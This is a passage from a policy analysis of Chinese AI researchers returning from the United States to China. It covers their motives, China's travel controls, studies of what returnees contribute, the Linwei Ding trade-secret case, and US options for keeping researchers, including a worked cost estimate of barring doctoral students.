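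Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, where he worked on the Gemini models, before joining ByteDance in early 2025. After that long a career in America, he probably no longer needed an H-1B, so visa trouble is a poor explanation for his move. The new job put him in charge of basic research on AI models at one of China's largest technology companies.

Yao Shunyu was much earlier in his career. He finished a doctorate at Princeton in 2024, worked on AI agents at OpenAI, and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. (Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that year and did not return to China.) The $100,000 fee, announced a few months before Yao's appointment, did not apply to people who already held work visas or, in general, to graduates changing visas inside the United States. Tencent gave Yao responsibility that someone about a year out of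 graduate school would rarely get at OpenAI.

All four men received more authority in China, which suggests that the chance to lead matters to top researchers. But Chinese institutions had strong reasons to promote researchers this famous. A list like this would not include a less prominent engineer who goes home after failing to get a visa.

### Family

Family may matter more to less famous researchers. In a 2024 survey of Chinese graduate students in American science and engineering programmes, about half planned to go home. Of those, 41 percent gave family reunification as their main reason, the most common answer. The figures come second-hand from Kim's *Coming Home*, a blog post for the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank.

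Kim links the result to China's one-child policy, which ran from 1980 to 2015. Many researchers now in their thirties and forties have no siblings to help care for ageing parents. This would make returns rise over time even if neither government changed its policies. It would also fit the tendency to return seven to ten years after a doctorate, though that is also when many researchers are ready to lead a laboratory or start a company.

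Kim also reports that students who had experienced discrimination on campus were 4.6 times more likely to plan to return. Discrimination may well have changed their minds, but students who already felt out of place in America may also have been more likely to notice and report it. Plans can also change, especially when a good job offer arrives.

### Reasons not to return

Working conditions in China put some people off. Its technology industry is known for "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. The country's highest court declared the schedule illegal in 2021, but it persists. University researchers answer to institutions under Communist Party leadership, and for years officials have held the passports of some academics and other public employees.

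In 2026 the Chinese government extended travel controls to AI staff at private companies. People doing advanced work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). The rules cover some founders, researchers and executives, but it isn't clear which ones. In April officials also told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

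These controls could keep researchers in China while discouraging others from going there. Someone at an American laboratory who might have tried a job in Beijing for a few years now has to consider whether they would be free to leave, even for a conference. If China's retention rate keeps rising, part of the increase may come from people who would have left if they could. Damien Ma of Carnegie China has said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

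China has had little success attracting researchers from other countries. The Straits Times reports that over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants. In October 2025 it also opened the K visa, which lets science and technology graduates come without a job offer. Yet few Americans have taken AI research jobs there.

Comparing Chinese researchers with other foreign researchers provides some of the best evidence on what draws them back. The H-1B fees apply to every nationality, and many of China's grants are open to foreigners. If American visa costs and Chinese money were enough on their own, many Indian and European researchers would be moving to China too. Instead, some American technology companies have responded to the visa rules by expanding in India. Chinese researchers differ from the others because they have family, language and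 professional ties to China, and because American investigators have treated them with particular suspicion. Both factors apply mainly to Chinese researchers, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

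## What a return costs and what US policy could do

When a researcher leaves an American laboratory for a Chinese one, the United States loses that person's future work but keeps much of what the person knew, because former colleagues know it too. China gains both the future work and the knowledge. The American loss therefore differs in size from the Chinese gain, and a policy that reduces one may do little to reduce the other.

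### What moves with a researcher

Losing a researcher's labour matters less when the employer can easily fill the post. A university with many applicants can soon replace a postdoctoral researcher, but a company may struggle to replace the person directing the training of its next model.

Returnees are important carriers of tacit knowledge, as Tian argues in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, but some of that knowledge soon becomes outdated. Tricks for training a 2024 model are probably of little use by late 2026, though knowing which questions are worth asking may stay useful for an entire career.

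Returnees also bring contacts. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019) found that they keep publishing with researchers in the country they left. These collaborations connect China to foreign science, but they also let former colleagues see what Chinese laboratories are doing. However, Lizzi Lee told Times Higher Education that some returnees "definitely lose international collaborators".

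Other researchers may follow one who returns. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was already established at Tsinghua when he helped persuade the quantum scientist Duan Luming to leave the University of Michigan and join him in 2018. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, a 2024 paper by Hannas, Chang and Chou for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the recruitment. Lee worries more about the students who no longer come, who would have been the postdocs and professors of the next decade.

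### What Chinese science gains

The most detailed evidence on what Chinese science gains from returnees comes from a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, which SCCEI summarises. They analysed more than 600,000 papers that over 1.2 million scholars published in highly selective journals between 2003 and 2022. The number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned in all, more than half of them from the United States.

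Working with anyone abroad might improve a scientist's research, so to isolate the effect of returnees, Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad before writing their first paper with a returnee. The quality of these scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent in the year of that paper and about 15 percent three years later. The result held up under several statistical methods, which makes it fairly good evidence that returnees caused the gain, though returnees may choose to work with people whose work is already improving.

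The paper's largest figure is only an association. Among scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author, one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17 percent gain in quality. The association was weaker across all local scientists. Ru and colleagues controlled for how strong the institution already was, but a university that wins new government money can hire returnees and buy better equipment at the same time. Oddly, scientists who never worked with a returnee appear to gain more than those who did. They may have started from lower scores, which would make a similar improvement a larger percentage.

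The paper covers no computer science journals, so applying it to AI is an inference. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences, and AI could resemble either group. Training a large model requires a lot of unpublished practical know-how, which suggests that returnees could matter a great deal. But returning scientists may have contributed partly through their familiarity with elite journals, and AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where authors working in China are already the largest national group. A returnee joining a Chinese AI laboratory today probably brings less that is new than a chemist did in 2006.

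These gains also don't measure American losses. Scientists of Chinese ethnicity working in China increased their share of citations in these fields from about 2 percent to 25 percent over the two decades, while the share for those in the United States stayed roughly flat.

### The CSET argument

Hannas and colleagues think a scientist's return may harm the United States less than people assume, and may not be China's best option either. They argue that the strongest scientists tend to stay abroad, that those who go back may become less productive, and that China can learn a lot from the ones who stay.

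The main example is Gao Huajian, a physicist who spent about 40 years abroad, mostly at leading American universities, before joining Tsinghua in January 2024. While working in Germany, Gao was "overseas director" of a Chinese government laboratory for materials science. He later spent more than two months a year working in China. More than 20 of the 72 doctoral students and postdocs he trained became leading figures in Chinese research. China was benefiting from Gao's work long before he moved, so his return changed less than the headlines implied.

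The claim that the strongest scientists stay abroad comes from a 2023 study of the Young Thousand Talents programme, which recruits early-career scientists to China. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared 399 scientists who accepted its offers with 73 who refused. Those who accepted had been in roughly the top 15 percent of their peers in number of publications, while those who refused had been in the top 10 percent.

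The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* reports that, after returning, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than similar scientists who stayed abroad, and 144 percent more as last author, the position that usually marks the head of a laboratory. This is the study's other main result, which Hannas and colleagues leave out. Before returning, only 14 percent of the recruits had held faculty posts abroad, compared with 89 percent of those who refused. Much of the gain came from money and staff. Once Shi and colleagues allowed for funding and team size, the recruits' lead in last-author papers fell from 144 percent to about 40 percent.

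The host countries mostly lost junior members of other people's teams, while China gained heads of laboratories. This supports the view that the United States may lose fairly little when a researcher returns, but it counts against the idea that China would have done better to leave these scientists abroad.

The evidence that returnees become less productive is weaker. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2022 thesis that found that recruits' output fell 30 percent after they returned. But *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,563 recruits and found that they received about 34 percent more citations a year than matched scientists who had not moved between countries. The gap was small in the first years, when recruits were setting up their laboratories, and then widened. A before-and-after comparison could easily capture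 the early disruption but miss the later gain.

Huang and colleagues matched scientists on their past publications and citations, which can't account for promise that the programme's selectors saw but a publication record doesn't show. Still, they found larger gains in fields they classed as needing a lot of money, including computer science.

The argument about people who stay abroad is stronger, but it applies better to universities than to companies. A professor can hold a second post in China and publish with colleagues there. An engineer at OpenAI or Google generally can't, so moving may be the main lawful way for that engineer to bring know-how to a Chinese laboratory. Most of the ten AI returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up also don't fit the pattern of weaker scientists going home.

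### The Linwei Ding case

Supporters of tighter limits on Chinese nationals can point to Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, a Chinese company was considering Ding as its chief technology officer, and he was setting up his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

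Ding also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In January 2026 a jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web explains in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, and a Chinese company isn't the Chinese government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's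 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding faced up to ten years in prison for each theft count. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The State Department sanctioned his business network in October, while he was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

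One employee with access to the right files can take a great deal. But Ding took documents, not tacit knowledge, and a company can restrict and monitor downloads whatever its employees' nationality. It cannot similarly stop people from remembering what they learned. The case is therefore a better argument for security inside AI companies than for admitting fewer doctoral students.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party would reply that the court's distinction between a company and the state matters less in practice because of China's military-civil fusion policy. That may be true, but prosecutors still have to prove what a particular defendant intended.

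### Proposals for keeping researchers

Hannas and colleagues want American institutions to offer higher salaries and better-funded laboratories. They also propose faster citizenship for the most talented scientists, clear rules on sharing data and technology, and an end to prosecutions for marginal infractions. Xie and colleagues found a fear of applying for federal grants, which clear rules might ease.

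Higher pay is likely to matter more in universities than in large AI companies, which already tend to pay more than their Chinese rivals. The Young Thousand Talents results suggest giving early-career researchers the money to run their own laboratories. Before they returned, the recruits received an average of $4,439 a year in research grants, compared with $30,365 for those who refused the offer. American companies could also give talented researchers control of a team sooner, as Tencent did with Yao Shunyu.

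*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) calls on the United States to compete "much more aggressively" for foreign talent and to improve science and mathematics teaching in schools. It doesn't propose a particular visa or budget. Better schools would make American laboratories less dependent on foreign students, but slowly, because a child who is ten now would finish a doctorate in about 2043.

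A president could also end Proclamation 10043, the 2020 entry ban. That would let American universities admit strong applicants the ban now excludes, but it would also remove a safeguard against students with ties to the Chinese military. Universities and the government would then have to judge the risk person by person.

### Barring 100 doctoral students

The House committee would rather the United States trained fewer Chinese researchers in sensitive fields. Simon accepts that limiting access may weaken China, but sees the competition as between two research systems rather than a race for individual scientists.

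At the official stay rate of 83 percent, barring 100 Chinese doctoral students would prevent about 17 from taking their training out of the United States, but it would also deprive American employers of about 83 researchers who would have stayed. The bar would be worthwhile only if the average departure did more than about 4.9 times as much harm to the United States as the average stay does good.

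The answer depends heavily on the stay rate:

| Stay rate used | Researchers lost per departure prevented |
|---|---|
| 95% (Chinese computer science graduates' plans, 2016–17) | 19 |
| 83% (Chinese science and engineering graduates, about five years on) | 4.9 |
| 63% (all foreign computer and mathematical science graduates, about ten years on) | 1.7 |

The 63 percent figure best supports a bar, but many who leave within ten years have spent much of that time working in American laboratories. Some graduates who leave also go to countries other than China, so the average departure does less harm.

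A supporter of the bar could reply that averages are misleading because a few people do most of the harm. If one of the 17 founded a company like Moonshot AI or solved a difficult problem for a military laboratory, that person's effect could outweigh those of many ordinary researchers. But a few people also produce most of the benefits. If exceptional researchers are as likely to stay as everyone else, about five stay for each one who leaves. The best researchers may be somewhat more likely to return to China, but they would have to be far more likely to return to reverse that ratio.

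People who stay can also pass on knowledge, as Gao did. If these leaks cancelled a quarter of the benefit from each person who stayed, the harm from the average departure would still have to be about 3.7 times the benefit from the average stay, before subtracting leaks, for the bar to make sense. If that harm and benefit were equal, leaks would have to cancel about four-fifths of the benefit to justify the bar.

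The calculation also leaves out what the 100 students would do if they were barred. Most would probably still become researchers, many of them in China. Barring them would deny China at most 17 people with American training, but might give it dozens of able researchers who would otherwise have worked in the United States.

A narrower ban is easier to defend if it targets students who are much more likely than average to leave or to work on weapons. Proclamation 10043 is an attempt to do this, but the House committee's enrolment figures don't show how well it works.

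### Researchers who never apply

Most of these proposals concern people who are already in the United States or want to come, but most of China's gain has come from people who never left China. A better offer from a Californian employer could not have kept most of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers in the United States, because they had never studied or worked there.

Faster citizenship could attract some of these students before they choose a doctoral programme, because they consider where they will be able to work afterwards. They would have to believe that the offer would still exist when they graduated, which is hard after the reversals of 2025. Ending Proclamation 10043 would again allow entry to the people it excludes and might reassure others. Neither measure would make Chinese universities and companies less attractive, so many strong students would still stay in China.

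School reform would not bring any Chinese-born researchers to America, though it could eventually produce more American ones. Tighter limits would increase the number who never come. Better company security would probably have little effect unless Chinese employees felt it was aimed at them.

Hannas and colleagues also propose letting American scientists work temporarily in Chinese laboratories while keeping their jobs at home, and encouraging returnees to maintain their links with American institutions. Both measures could help the United States learn from researchers who stay in China. China has long used the same approach with its own scientists abroad. The visits would give American researchers some access to tacit knowledge in China without requiring anyone to emigrate, although visitors could also pass on knowledge, and leading Chinese AI companies might not let them in.
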